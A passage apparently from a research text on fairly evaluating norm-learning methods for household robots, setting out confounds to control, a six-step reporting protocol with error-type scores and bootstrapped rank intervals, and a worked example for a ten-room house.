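| Condition | How it can decide the winner | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | Kasenberg and colleagues used a norm planner in one task and a reward maximiser in the other | Run every learner on both kinds of demonstrator |
| Task reward | Cho and colleagues' reward learners had to infer it | Give it to every learner, then to none that can work without it |
| Vocabulary | The true norm may be easy to state in only one learner's language | Supply the same features, and include norms that suit other formats |
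| Memory | A learner may not observe whether it has reached the green region | Run every learner with and without the automaton's memory |
| Planner | Hugessen and colleagues used SAC and their rivals used PPO | Retrain policies from every output with one algorithm |
| Use of the output | Yue and colleagues compared fixed penalties with constraints | Try each output both ways where possible |
| Tuning | One team may search more settings for its own method | Allow the same number of trials, on tasks outside the test |
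| Seeds | Three or five runs can produce a clean sweep by luck | Use the same number for each method, and more than five |

For the last row, if two methods are equally good and ties don't occur, one or the other will win all three paired runs a quarter of the time. With five runs this happens one time in 16, and with ten, about one time in 500.

Giving every learner the same information sometimes changes the method, for example when a reward learner receives the task reward or a cost learner receives the automaton's memory. The tester should list these runs as separate entries, with names such as "reward learner, reward known", and keep the entry for the ordinary version.

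### A reporting protocol

1. Before running any learner, write down the intended use, the scores and which of them is the main one. Fix the test trips, the cut-off for penalties, the range of violation prices and the planner at the same time.
2. Include at least one score for each kind of error that could occur in that use:

| Kind of error | Score | Use that the score informs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed prohibition | Violation rate on tempting trips | Work among people whom a violation would harm |
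| Invented prohibition | Over-restriction, by trips and by rooms | Work in which delays or refusals are costly |
| Wrong weight | Regret over a range of prices | Work in which the residents accept trade-offs |
| Wrong feature | Pairs of counterfactual queries | Moving the robot to another building or task |
| Wrong priority | Weighted rank correlation | Places where norms often conflict |
| Wrong statement of the norm | Rule recovery | Settings in which someone will read and correct the rules |

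3. Add the planner with the true norm, the planner with no norm and a ban on everything to every table.
4. Give an uncertainty interval for each learner's rank as well as for its score. To do this, draw seeds and test environments at random with replacement, recompute the ranks, and repeat a few thousand times. Report the range that contains 95% of each learner's ranks and how often each learner came first.
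5. Publish every score chosen in step 1. Where two of them rank the learners differently, change one thing at a time, such as the price or the planner's treatment of penalties, until the order switches, and report what switched it.
6. State which use each result supports.

Step 4 can be worked out exactly because drawing four trips with replacement from the four gives only 256 equally likely samples. At a price of 5, the constraint learner has the lowest regret, or ties for it, in all of them. Second place is less certain. The reward learner beats the rule learner in 68% of samples, loses in 25% and ties in the rest. Trip 5 would put the reward learner first, but none of the samples contains it. The interval therefore accounts for chance in drawing trips like these four, but not for kinds of trip missing from the test.

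For the ten-room house, the statement in step 6 might be that the rule learner suits residents who want no intrusions on these four trips and can put up with detours. The constraint learner suits residents who would accept an intrusion at a penalty between 2 and 12. The reward learner's subtractions are the best starting point for a planner that treats them as bans, if nobody changes bedrooms.
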